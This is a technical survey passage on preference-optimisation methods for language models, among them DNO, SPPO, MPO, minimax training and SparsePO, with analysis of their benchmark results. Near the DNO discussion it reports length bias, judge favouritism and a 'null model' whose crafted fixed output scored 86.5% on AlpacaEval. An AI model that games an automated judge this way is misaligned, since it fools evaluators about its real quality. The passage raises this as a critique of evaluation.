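Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) keeps INPO's target but changes the data and adds a term to the loss. Each pair contains one response from an earlier policy and one from an "explorer", a policy chosen to reveal opponents the learner has little information about. ENPO estimates how often each response beats the current policy and fits the differences between the two estimates by squared error. The added term rewards the new policy for keeping its own recent responses likely, which stabilises the update while the explorer searches elsewhere.

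XPO, an exploratory form of DPO, uses its extra term for the opposite purpose. The term makes responses from the reference policy less likely, so that the policy being trained tries others. This optimistic exploration makes sense when each response has a fixed reward, because the learner only has to find good responses, whereas in a game it must also find the opponents that would beat it.

Nan and colleagues report that ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/β. Finding the best explorer is a hard optimisation problem, so DENPO, their version for language models, uses a simpler substitute. A third version, BENPO, has a stronger guarantee: its total regret grows only with log T. However, it needs extra optimisation steps that are less practical for large models than in theory.

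### Win rates within a group as rewards

Reinforcement learning is still an alternative to these losses. SPO's version for prompts already takes its rewards from comparisons within a group, and SPPO's estimate contains the same information. It averages win rates over all k responses, including a tie with the response itself, so

ŵ(y) − 1/2 = (k − 1)/(2k) · r(y)

where r(y) is SPO's reward, the average margin over the other responses. With five responses, SPPO's signal is 0.4 times SPO's. The main difference is timing. SPPO generates its responses once per round and then fits a fixed dataset, while an algorithm such as PPO draws new ones throughout training. MPO also uses preference probabilities as rewards for reinforcement learning, but it compares each response with one from the frozen opponent instead of with others in the same group.

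Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, already samples several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The average serves as the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need a separate network to estimate one. GRPO can use win rates as the rewards with no other change, and their group average is known in advance. SPO's rewards always sum to zero within a group, so subtracting their average has no effect.

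Dividing by the standard deviation does have an effect, because it makes a near-tie push the policy as hard as a unanimous preference. In the earlier example of one response that beats three others, SPO's rewards of 1 and −1/3 become about 1.73 and −0.58. If the winner's margin over the others were only 0.02, SPO's rewards would be 0.02 and about −0.007, but division would again turn them into about 1.73 and −0.58.

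One reason to standardise reward-model scores is that they have no natural scale. Win rates already have a scale, which reflects the strength of a preference. Losing this information through standardisation would matter most near a minimax winner, where all the responses the policy uses have the same expected reward. The remaining differences within a group come from which responses the policy happened to sample, and dividing by a small standard deviation would amplify them. Developers who want to follow SPO's update more closely can leave out the division.

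## Results with language models

Nearly every paper that introduces a minimax method for language models reports better benchmark scores for the method than for the baselines. How strongly these results support minimax training depends on which baselines were used and whether the benchmarks could detect a minimax policy.

Most of the papers use AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts and a fixed opponent. Arena-Hard also uses a fixed opponent, but its 500 prompts are harder. In MT-Bench, a judge scores answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

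### The first experiments

In 2023, Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarising Reddit posts. A larger language model, PaLM 2, compared the trained models in pairs, and the best versions of Nash-MD beat a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Few later studies include this reward-model baseline.

In 2024 Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with SPPO for three rounds, using preferences from PairRM, a small model with 0.4 billion parameters. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 17.1% to 28.5%. The strongest of the repeated DPO and IPO baselines, Snorkel's DPO model, was also trained with PairRM and reached 26.4%. Without the length adjustment, the two models were almost level, at 31.0% for SPPO and 30.2% for DPO, though the DPO model's answers were a quarter longer. On Arena-Hard, SPPO scored 23.3% and the DPO model 20.7%.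 On MT-Bench they scored 7.59 and 7.58, barely above the original Mistral model's 7.51. When training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%.

PairRM can also improve the answers without any training. When the original Mistral model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and PairRM picked the best, the length-controlled win rate rose to 22.5%, a gain nearly half as large as SPPO's.

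In Rosset and colleagues' largest run of DNO, also in 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a length-controlled win rate of 33% against GPT-4 Turbo. However, GPT-4 Turbo also rated the training responses and wrote the teacher's answers.

Methods that assume a single score did at least as well on this benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO, scored 44.7%, according to figures that Tsai and colleagues collected, while the same starting model trained with SPPO scored 38.8%. The two papers differ in too many details for a fair comparison of the losses, but SimPO's result shows that a high score on AlpacaEval doesn't require a minimax method.

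### An independent test of DNO

In the second half of 2024, Tsai and colleagues rebuilt the practical form of DNO from its published description and ran it on two small open models. GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers and rated all the responses. Each of three rounds used a different third of the prompts, which came from UltraFeedback. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4o, which was also the judge, and includes a larger model from each family for comparison.

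| Model | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| – after offline DPO | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| – after three rounds of DNO | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| – after offline DPO | 7.1% | 5.9% | 1,465 |
| – after three rounds of DNO | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |
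| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct v0.1 | 23.1% | 18.8% | 1,464 |

DNO clearly improved both models on this benchmark and beat offline DPO by 8.3 points with Llama and 11.4 with Mistral. Since the practical form of DNO minimises the DPO loss, these gaps come from the data and the repeated rounds. Offline DPO trained on UltraFeedback's responses, which came from models from 2023 or earlier, whereas DNO trained on fresh responses and GPT-4o's answers. Separating the effect of the data from that of the repeated rounds would require training offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round, with the same number of updates. Tsai and colleagues mention this experiment but did not run it.

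The researchers also ran SPPO and online DPO on Llama. SPPO ended at 31.3% and online DPO at 29.9%, both slightly below the starting model. The researchers draw no conclusion about either method, because they tuned only the learning rate and tried just two values. Across their experiments, the choice between those values changed win rates against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, by 5 to 10 points. Poor tuning can therefore lower a baseline's win rate by as much as the improvement most papers in this field report.

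To find out which parts of DNO matter, they removed or changed one at a time in a separate set of runs on Llama:

| Version | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No answers from the teacher | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always counts as the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
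| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Each change lowers the length-adjusted win rate by 6 to 9 points. The last version started from a different checkpoint and scored 9.9 points lower than a full run from that checkpoint. Most of the differences disappear in the raw win rates. Only the version restricted to the teacher's wins falls noticeably behind in the table, by about 3 points, though the version without earlier pairs also loses 3.5 raw points against the full run from the same checkpoint. The evidence for most of these components therefore depends on the length adjustment, and the full procedure produced the longest answers.

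One variant of DNO uses one response per prompt instead of five, so the model learns only from comparisons between its own response and the teacher's answer. This variant scored 44.9%, slightly more than the full procedure, with a tenth as many pairs. Another variant removes the teacher's answers and compares only the model's own responses. It scored 37.0%, the same as offline DPO and about 5 points above the starting model. Comparisons among the model's own responses, the part of DNO that most resembles self-play, therefore improved the model when used alone but brought no visible benefit when added to comparisons with a stronger teacher.

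Each result comes from a single training run. The standard error of a raw win rate on 805 prompts is at most 1.9 points, but that doesn't include variation between training runs. This variation could be large, since three runs with the default rating margin of two points scored 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7%. The last used separate scripts and a limit on training steps, so its lower score isn't pure chance, but the drop is about as large as the effect of removing a component. Among the runs with that setup, raising the margin from one point to five reduced the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815 and changed the win rate by at most 2.4 points.

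### Longer answers and familiar judges

Language-model judges tend to prefer long answers, and DNO's rating step did not control for length. Llama's answers grew by 69% over three rounds, and Mistral's became more than five times as long. About 5% of Llama's answers reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. When Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on good responses before applying DNO, its answers stayed near 2,000 characters and its win rate was 12.6%, compared with 18.4% without the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had already made the model slightly worse before DNO, so length may not explain the whole difference.

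The length-controlled win rate is supposed to correct for this problem. AlpacaEval fits a regression to the judge's verdicts and estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's. But the results of offline DPO on Llama are a reason to treat this estimate with caution. Against GPT-4-0613, the trained model's raw win rate was 54.1%, 8 points below the starting model's, but its length-controlled win rate was 66.4%, 17 points above the starting model's. The average length of the trained and starting models' answers differed by only 3%, so the adjustment must reflect something besides average length. The regression can raise a model's score if its longest answers are its worst, for instance because they ramble or break off at the length limit. This could also be why the full version of DNO, which has the longest answers in the second table, is the only model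 there whose score rises noticeably after the adjustment.

The other difficulty is that GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the training responses, supplied the opponent's answers and judged the contest. In each round, a GPT-4o answer was the winner in between 23% and 67% of the training pairs, so a student could raise its score by sounding like GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues cite a study of "preference leakage", a measure of how far a judge favours models that learned from a related model's output. The average was about 24% when the judge had also produced that output, and 3% to 9% when the two models belonged to the same family. These figures come from other experiments, so they cannot be used to correct the scores here.

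Using a different model for the ratings is a partial check for favouritism. With Llama 3.1 70B as the rater, the small Llama model reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.1%, which is 62% of the gain it made with GPT-4o. Its raw win rate was nearly unchanged, at 47.5%. With Mistral Large, the Mistral model kept 82% of its gain. DNO evidently works without GPT-4o's ratings. However, the check doesn't rule out favouritism, because GPT-4o was still the benchmark's judge and the researchers kept no record of which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs. Another study they cite gives further reason to distrust high scores. In it, a "null model" that returned the same specially crafted text to every prompt achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

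### Newer methods

Wang and colleagues tested MPO, which periodically replaces both the opponent and the reference policy, on safety. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts that invite harmful answers and scored its outputs with a separate "cost" model, where lower is safer. The average cost on one dataset fell from 6.4 to −11.4 over three rounds. A run without self-play, using the same number of prompts, lowered it only to −4.2. When GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the starting model's, MPO won 79.5% of comparisons and lost 9.6%, while the run without self-play won 30.1% and lost 15.7%.

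The MPO paper concludes that self-play is necessary because a policy trained on pairwise preferences can overfit to a fixed opponent. That may be right, but MPO replaces the opponent and the reference policy together, so stopping self-play also leaves the policy tied to its original reference. Fixing only the reference policy also reduced performance significantly, so part of the benefit of self-play may come from a looser KL penalty. The gains in general abilities were small. A Llama-3-8B model's average score on six standard tests rose from 33.2% to 34.0% over four rounds.

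*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* has the broadest set of baselines. All the methods started from Gemma-2-9B-it, and GPT-5-mini was the judge.

| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15% | 44.97% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35% | 45.63% | 6.87 |
| SimPO | 55.16% | 45.04% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97% | 43.89% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09% | 48.03% | 6.95 |
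| TD-MNPO | 57.27% | 52.26% | 7.03 |

TD-MNPO, the version that mixes in earlier policies, has the highest score in every column. Its 1.2-point lead over INPO on AlpacaEval is smaller than the likely sampling error. Its 4.2-point lead on Arena-Hard is larger, but a simple win rate on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the table gives one score per method with no measure of variation between runs. SPPO scored below the starting model on Arena-Hard.

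The paper also claims better reasoning, but the evidence is weak. TD-MNPO solved one of the 30 competition problems in AIME-24 (3.33%), and the baselines solved none. Its average on seven tests of knowledge, instruction following and common sense was 0.8 points above the starting model's, but nine tenths of that gain came from GPQA, a science test on which it answered ten more of the 198 questions correctly. HT-MNPO, the version with several reward models, reached 59.64% on AlpacaEval with one of them, but it had feedback from three reward models, while the baselines had feedback from one.

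Nan and colleagues are unusual in reporting three training runs for every method. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds and compared DENPO, which searches for unfamiliar opponents, with INPO and with XPO, the exploratory form of DPO. Two different judges scored the AlpacaEval answers. The figures are length-controlled win rates, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Method | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: GPT-4 Turbo |
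|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 28.6% |
| XPO | 47.1 ± 1.5% | 40.8 ± 0.6% |
| INPO, default step size | 53.7 ± 0.4% | 45.8 ± 0.5% |
| DENPO, default step size | 52.0 ± 1.3% | 44.3 ± 0.8% |
| INPO, largest step size | 30.2 ± 2.4% | 26.8 ± 1.6% |
| DENPO, largest step size | 58.3 ± 1.0% | 47.9 ± 1.5% |

At the default step size, DENPO is no better than INPO. It does better with larger steps, where INPO deteriorates and eventually falls below the starting model. DENPO is therefore clearly more stable, but it is less clear that its best possible performance is higher. INPO did best with the smallest step size tested and DENPO with the largest, so even smaller steps might have helped INPO and even larger ones DENPO. DENPO leads the best INPO setting by 4.6 points when GPT-4o-mini is the judge and by 2.1 points when GPT-4 Turbo is.

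INPO beat XPO by 5 to 7 points, which is the more informative result for minimax methods in general. But both learned from the same reward model, which cannot produce circular preferences, so INPO's lead did not come from handling them. The game-based updates may simply be good ways to optimise an ordinary reward.

The studies differ most in what they compare against:

| Study | Source of training preferences | Main baselines | Includes RL on a reward model |
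|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | Pairwise preference model | Reward-based RLHF | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Pairwise preference model | Repeated DPO and IPO | No |
| Tsai and colleagues | Ratings from a language model | Fine-tuning, offline DPO | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Pairwise preference model | Fine-tuning, MPO without self-play | No |
| *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* | Reward models | DPO, SimPO, SPPO, INPO | No |
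| Nan and colleagues | Reward model | XPO, INPO | No |
| Pásztor and colleagues | Pairwise preference model | RLOO, Nash-MD-PG | Yes |

The evidence for minimax training over standard RLHF thus comes from a 2023 summarisation experiment and the small Stackelberg experiment described earlier, and minimax-style methods did better in both. The other studies show at most that a minimax method beats some version of DPO.

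### A win rate against one opponent is a single score

Even a perfect benchmark of this kind would be the wrong test of how a method handles non-transitive preferences. As with IPO, a fixed opponent turns the win rate into an ordinary reward, so cycles among the policy's possible responses don't affect the result.

Suppose three laboratories each set up a leaderboard for the three-option example, with a different fixed opponent:

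| Opponent always gives | Best policy on this leaderboard | Its win rate | Minimax winner's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Always c | 100% | 50% |
| b | Always a | 70% | 50% |
| c | Always b | 100% | 50% |

A different policy comes first on each of the three leaderboards, and each of these policies loses to another one most of the time. The minimax winner scores 50% on all three leaderboards and never comes first. Anyone who used one of these leaderboards to choose a training method would reject the method that works as intended.

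Comparing a model with one fixed opponent can show that it is not the minimax winner, but cannot confirm that it is. A true minimax winner, chosen from all possible responses, would win at least half of its comparisons with GPT-4o under the judge in question. The Mistral model trained with DNO wins only 18.5%, presumably because a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 cannot write such answers. The Llama model won 388 comparisons, lost 416 and tied one, which is statistically indistinguishable from parity. This result is consistent with the model being the minimax winner, but also with other possibilities, such as an untested opponent beating it easily.

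### Round-robins and trained rivals

The improvement that takes the least effort is a round-robin, which compares every model with every other and scores each by its worst result instead of its average. Wu and colleagues ran one with the base model and the models from every training round of DPO, IPO and SPPO. The judge was PairRM, which compares two responses directly and can represent cycles. PairRM was also the judge in training, so the round-robin tested the same game that SPPO tries to solve. In each method, later training rounds beat earlier ones. SPPO and IPO both beat DPO throughout. SPPO was ahead of IPO for two rounds, but IPO won in the last.

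SPPO's final policy was not the minimax winner for PairRM, because at least one rival had a win rate above 50% against it. Wu and colleagues attribute IPO's success to PairRM's bias towards long answers, since IPO's answers were longer and did worse with GPT-4 as the judge. This explanation is reasonable, but the bias is part of the preferences that SPPO was supposed to optimise. By their account, SPPO did better on outside benchmarks partly because it exploited PairRM's bias less.

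A round-robin can still miss weaknesses, because it includes only the rivals that someone trained. Averaging over prompts can also hide cycles. A minimax policy must win at least half the time against any rival on each prompt, but a model with good average win rates may still lose to different rivals on different prompts.

The more demanding test is to train a rival specifically to beat the finished policy. Researchers would freeze the policy and train a copy of it with reinforcement learning, using the copy's win rate against the frozen policy as the reward. They would then measure how often the copy wins on new prompts. This win rate is only a lower bound on what the best rival could achieve, so every method under comparison would need a rival with the same training budget. A second judge, not used in training, would show whether the rival had found better answers or only a flaw in the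 first judge. If preference cycles matter in practice, these rivals should win more often against policies trained on a single score than against minimax policies.

Colaço Carr and colleagues applied this test to simulated robots, but the main results of the language-model studies above do not include it. Wang and colleagues did measure how much a player could gain by switching policy, but in Kuhn poker, a card game small enough for exact calculation. The final policies of standard reinforcement learning methods did not settle near the equilibrium in that game.

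In the Stackelberg experiment, the Leader and Follower together form one policy that answers without seeing the opponent's answer, which makes it something close to a trained rival. The Follower's 59.4% win rate against Nash-MD-PG therefore shows that the Nash-MD-PG model was some way from being a minimax winner. The KL penalty in Nash-MD-PG's objective explains part of the gap, and incomplete training probably explains the rest.

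Such tests need far more prompts than the usual benchmarks contain. The earlier estimate, based on the cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, was that a minimax policy could gain at most 1.3 percentage points. An experiment needs about 11,600 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 51.3% win rate from an even split. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which is enough to detect only differences of about 5 points or more with the same reliability.

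### The case for keeping a reward model

Swamy, SPO's first author, later made a case for traditional reward-model RLHF in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), written with a partly different group. The paper examines why online training does better in practice than fitting a policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons. Reinforcement learning cannot add information about what people want, because the model that scores the policy's new responses learned from those same comparisons. If reward models and policies can represent exactly the same preferences, both methods lead to the policy that makes the observed comparisons most likely.

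The paper favours the explanation mentioned earlier, that learning to judge answers is easier than learning to write them. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are optimal for some simple judge, a small part of those the network could represent. Direct fitting searches the whole space, so it needs more data to find an equally good policy.

This argument weakens one of the usual reasons for preferring minimax methods, that they avoid a separate reward model. If the argument is right, a reward model is worth training because it makes better use of scarce comparisons. This is consistent with the original robot experiments, where a learned reward model helped most when the labels were noisy.

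A learned judge doesn't have to give each response a single score. It can instead be a pairwise preference model, which a policy can also train against online. Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Munos and colleagues that a model given both responses predicted preferences more accurately than a Bradley–Terry reward model. But a judge that can represent any pattern of preferences is more complicated to learn than a single scale. The same reasoning that favours reward models over direct fitting therefore gives some reason to prefer a single scale, unless preferences cycle often enough to make it wrong.

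Training on fresh responses could plausibly be enough to explain DNO's lead in the re-implementation. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points without using a game, and DNO's lead was about as large. The tasks and judges differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

To isolate the effect of the minimax objective, researchers would have to fit a reward model and a pairwise model to the same human comparisons, then train one policy on each with the same algorithm and the same number of fresh responses. Pásztor and colleagues came closest when they trained reward-based and game-based policies from the same human ratings, but their model had only 0.5 billion parameters.

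## Sparse preference optimisation

Unlike the minimax methods, sparse preference optimisation (SparsePO) keeps DPO's single score per response. It changes how much each token contributes to that score.

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so DPO's implicit score is a sum:

β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = β Σ log( π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) )

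Here y_t is the token at position t, and s_t is the prompt followed by all the tokens before it. Every token's log-ratio has the same coefficient. If raters reject an answer because of one insulting word, DPO also pushes down the probability of the harmless words around it. The exception is an opening that both responses share, because its terms cancel when DPO subtracts one response's score from the other's. Once the responses differ, the terms no longer cancel, even where the words are the same.

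*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to assign a reward to each token in 1,000 samples. In preferred responses to instructions, 35.6% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the reward, while in question answering about half of the tokens did. The reward was therefore uneven, but spread over many tokens. These rewards are GPT-4's estimates, and the tokens it scored highly may not be the ones that decided the raters' choices.

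### Token-level DPO

SparsePO builds on token-level DPO (TDPO), which Zeng, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They had noticed that under DPO, the policy drifts from the reference faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones, and wanted to control this drift at each token.

TDPO treats every token as a separate decision. Let Q(s, z) be the expected reward of the finished response if the next token after the text s is z and the reference policy writes the rest. Let V(s) be the average of Q(s, z) over the tokens the reference policy might choose. The advantage A(s, z) = Q(s, z) − V(s) measures how much better z is than the reference policy's average choice. At each position, TDPO looks for the next-token probabilities that maximise

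E[A(s, z)] − β · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s))

This has the same form as the RLHF objective, so the solution does too:

π(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) · exp(Q(s, z)/β) / Z(s)

Solving for Q gives β log(π(z|s)/π_ref(z|s)) + β log Z(s). In DPO, the unknown constant cancels because both responses have the same prompt. Here Z(s) depends on all the text so far, which soon differs between the responses. But it is the same for every possible next token, so it cancels when we subtract the average V(s) from Q(s, z):

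A(s, z) = β log(π(z|s)/π_ref(z|s)) + β · KL(π_ref(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))

The KL term comes from averaging log(π/π_ref) under the reference policy, which gives −KL(π_ref ‖ π). This divergence has its arguments in the opposite order from the penalty in the objective, and it is large when the policy assigns very low probability to tokens that the reference policy often chooses.

The advantages along a response add up to its reward minus the expected reward at the start, which is the same for both responses. The Bradley–Terry probability that y beats y' is therefore σ of the difference between their summed advantages. The first version of TDPO fits this probability to the comparisons. Raising a preferred response's score can increase its KL term, which Zeng and colleagues thought could destabilise training. Their second version, TDPO2, treats that term as a constant when calculating gradients and scales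 the KL difference by a coefficient α.

In the TDPO paper's dialogue experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, TDPO2 scored 67.3% on a measure of agreement with the preferred responses, compared with 59.4% for DPO, and its responses were more varied. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, it also had a higher win rate than DPO and than PPO with a ready-made reward model. These gains may not carry over to other set-ups, since *TGDPO* (2025), which proposes a competing method, found that TDPO performed very close to DPO on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

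### Adding the masks

Christopoulou and colleagues argue that only some tokens need to stay close to the reference policy. They multiply the KL penalty at each position by a weight m(s):

E[A(s, z)] − β · m(s) · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s))

The solution is the same as before with βm(s) in place of β:

π(z|s) ∝ π_ref(z|s) · exp(Q(s, z)/(βm(s)))

A small weight lets the policy depart further from the reference at that position. The derivation then continues as in TDPO, and the weight multiplies both the log-ratio and the KL term in the advantage. The weight m(s) must be positive because the solution divides by it. It must also depend only on the preceding text, because log Z(s) would no longer cancel if the weight varied with the next token.

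The published loss is the average of −log σ(s(y_w) − s(y_l)), where the score of a response is

s(y) = β Σ m_u(t) · log( π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ) − β Σ m_d(t) · KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t))

The reward mask m_u weights the log-ratios, and the KL mask m_d weights the divergences. The two masks can be shared or separate, although the derivation supports only a shared mask.

The derivation also contains an error. In its last step, Christopoulou and colleagues replace the reference policy's average of log(π/π_ref) with KL(π ‖ π_ref), when it equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π). Their loss therefore subtracts a KL term where it should add one, and the two policies in that term are in the wrong order. They describe TDPO as the special case in which every weight is 1, but their published loss does not reduce to TDPO's. Its KL part pulls the policy towards the reference on preferred responses and pushes it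 away on rejected ones, while TDPO's first version does the reverse. The published loss may still work as a heuristic, and the experiments test it, assuming the code matches the paper.

### Computing the weights

The simpler of the two masks, MaPO, is computed directly from the reference model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it reads a response. For each layer output, MaPO averages the activations at each token and standardises the results across the response. It then averages these values over the feed-forward, attention and residual outputs of all layers. The mask has no parameters to train and serves as both m_u and m_d. The derivation assumes weights between 0 and 1, but standardised values average to zero over a response, so the formula as printed must give some tokens negative weights, which reverses their contribution.

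The other mask is learned. For each layer l, a small network computes

m^(l) = ReLU(h^(l) · w^(l) + b^(l))

where h^(l) is the reference model's internal representation of the token, and w^(l) and b^(l) are trainable. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A final trainable layer combines the results for all layers and applies ReLU again, so many weights can be exactly zero. For GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and 1,280 numbers per representation, a mask needs only about 46,000 parameters, compared with 774 million in the model itself. Separate masks need two such sets.

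The learned masks don't quite satisfy the derivation's conditions. The derivation divides by the masks, but they can be zero. They also use the representation of the token itself, so they may depend on more than the preceding text unless the implementation shifts the representations by one position.

The researchers first trained separate networks for preferred and rejected responses, but these overfitted. This is unsurprising, since training can lower the loss by adjusting the weights according to which response won instead of improving the policy.

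### An example with invented weights

Suppose raters prefer the review "A good film overall" to "A weak film overall". The numbers in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token. The two responses use the same weights.

| Word | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | KL, preferred | KL, rejected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| good / weak | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
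| film | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 |
| overall | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

The KL for "good" and "weak" is the same because it compares the policies' probabilities for every word that could follow "A".

With β = 1, DPO adds up the log-ratios and gets 0.3 for the preferred review and 0 for the rejected one. The gap of 0.3 corresponds to a predicted preference of 57%. The policy has learned to favour "good" over "weak", but the changes in "film" and "overall" offset most of this in the totals.

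SparsePO's score for the preferred review is 0.47, which is 0.68 (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.2) minus a weighted KL of 0.21. The same calculation gives −0.73 for the rejected review. The gap is now 1.20, so the predicted preference is 77%. In the next gradient step, the log-ratio part of DPO's loss pushes up "good", "film" and "overall" in the preferred review equally, with a strength of 0.43, while the shared opening "A" gets no net push. In SparsePO, the strength is 0.19 for "good", 0.05 for "overall" and zero for "film".

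The policy is identical in both calculations, yet the loss falls from 0.55 to 0.26. Learned masks can therefore reduce the training loss without improving the policy. Developers discard the masks after training, so this part of the reduction doesn't affect the text the model writes.

### One score per response, so no cycles

SparsePO's predicted preferences cannot form a cycle. The score s(y) depends on the prompt, the response y, the two policies and the masks, but not on the response that y is up against. The model's prediction is

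P(y ≻ y') = σ(s(y) − s(y'))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with s in place of r, so the earlier proof that scores cannot produce a cycle applies here too. The proof holds for shared and separate masks, for learned and activation-based weights, and for either sign of the KL term.

The worked example with options a, b and c shows this most clearly if each option is a single token. All three then follow the same text, so they have the same weight m, assuming the weight depends only on that text. They also have the same KL term, which cancels. SparsePO is then DPO with βm in place of β. With β = 0.2, it picks b about 88% of the time at m = 1 and 98.5% of the time at m = 0.5, where it matches the DPO policy at β = 0.1. Both policies lose most of their comparisons with a.

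The two policies also have the same loss because they fit the same scores, so the comparisons cannot determine the weight in this case. A low weight acts as a low β and lets the policy move further from the reference.

Token weights are compatible with cyclic preferences in principle. SPPO, for example, can follow a cycle because it fits log-ratios to win rates against the current policy, and replacing each log-ratio with a masked sum would not change those win rates. But the masked sum does not equal the change in the response's log-probability, so fitting it would not perform the multiplicative-weights update, and SPPO's guarantee would not apply.

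### The experiments

Christopoulou and colleagues tested SparsePO on four tasks. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and TDPO, and in some tasks with SimPO and DPOP, a version of DPO that penalises drops in the preferred response's probability. None of the experiments includes reinforcement learning with a reward model, so they cannot show that SparsePO is better than standard RLHF. This comparison would have been easy to add in the sentiment task, where a classifier's score for each review already serves as the true reward.

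GPT-2 Large completed the openings of film reviews, and a classifier labelled the more positive of two completions as preferred. The researchers trained each method with many values of β and plotted the reward against the KL divergence from the reference policy. MaPO did best at moderate divergence, where it had a higher reward than DPO and a similar reward to SimPO and the first version of TDPO. SparsePO matched MaPO's reward with separate masks and scored slightly lower with a shared mask.

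SparsePO's policies also diverged further from the reference than any baseline's, as expected if low weights act as a low β. The paper presents this as flexibility that could make responses more diverse. However, the usual RLHF objective scores a policy lower if it diverges further from the reference for the same reward. The sentiment experiment doesn't measure diversity, so it doesn't show that the extra divergence is useful.

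The share of reward-mask weights at zero began near 80%, rose slightly and then fell steadily, to as low as 20% in some runs. The researchers suggest that the mask first selects the most informative words and then adds others. The result is odd for a method based on sparsity, because a few opinion words should be enough for the task, but about 80% of tokens had nonzero weights by the end of those runs. These weights could still differ greatly in size.

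With larger values of β, more of the KL weights were zero and the policy stayed closer to the reference. The larger β is a more likely reason for this closeness than the mask, which the paper says allows fewer tokens to diverge. A zero weight removes a token's KL term from the loss, so by the paper's own reasoning it should give that token more freedom to diverge.

**Dialogue.** The researchers trained the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's comparisons of answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, then measured its general abilities. BBH and MuSR test reasoning, and IFEval tests instruction following. The average score also includes tests of mathematics and expert knowledge.

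| Method | BBH | MuSR | IFEval, by instruction | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.87 | 4.02 | 25.90 | 7.22 |
| DPO | 2.64 | 3.77 | 21.46 | 5.74 |
| TDPO | 3.01 | 4.30 | 20.62 | 5.71 |
| TDPO2 | 2.65 | 5.87 | 18.47 | 5.32 |
| SimPO | 2.10 | 4.36 | 19.90 | 5.45 |
| DPOP | 2.71 | 3.85 | 20.02 | 5.62 |
| MaPO | 3.60 | 3.94 | 22.78 | 6.45 |
| SparsePO, shared mask | 3.24 | 6.67 | 22.78 | 6.65 |
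| SparsePO, separate masks | 4.10 | 3.45 | 22.78 | 6.25 |

The paper's abstract claims an improvement of up to 2 percentage points on reasoning tasks over other preference methods, but doesn't specify which scores it compares. On BBH, SparsePO with separate masks beats SimPO by exactly 2.0 points, but beats the best baseline by only 1.1. On average, SparsePO with a shared mask scores 0.9 points higher than DPO, and nearly all of this gain comes from MuSR and IFEval. Every preference method averages lower than the fine-tuned model it started from, so SparsePO's advantage is mainly that it loses less ability than the others.

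The scores are also very low. The leaderboard rescales its multiple-choice tests so that random guessing earns about zero, and these small models score barely above that on most of them. All three masked versions scored 0.00 on the science test GPQA. A gain of one or two points at this level is weak evidence of better reasoning. The benchmarks don't measure whether the answers became more helpful or less harmful, which was the purpose of the training data.

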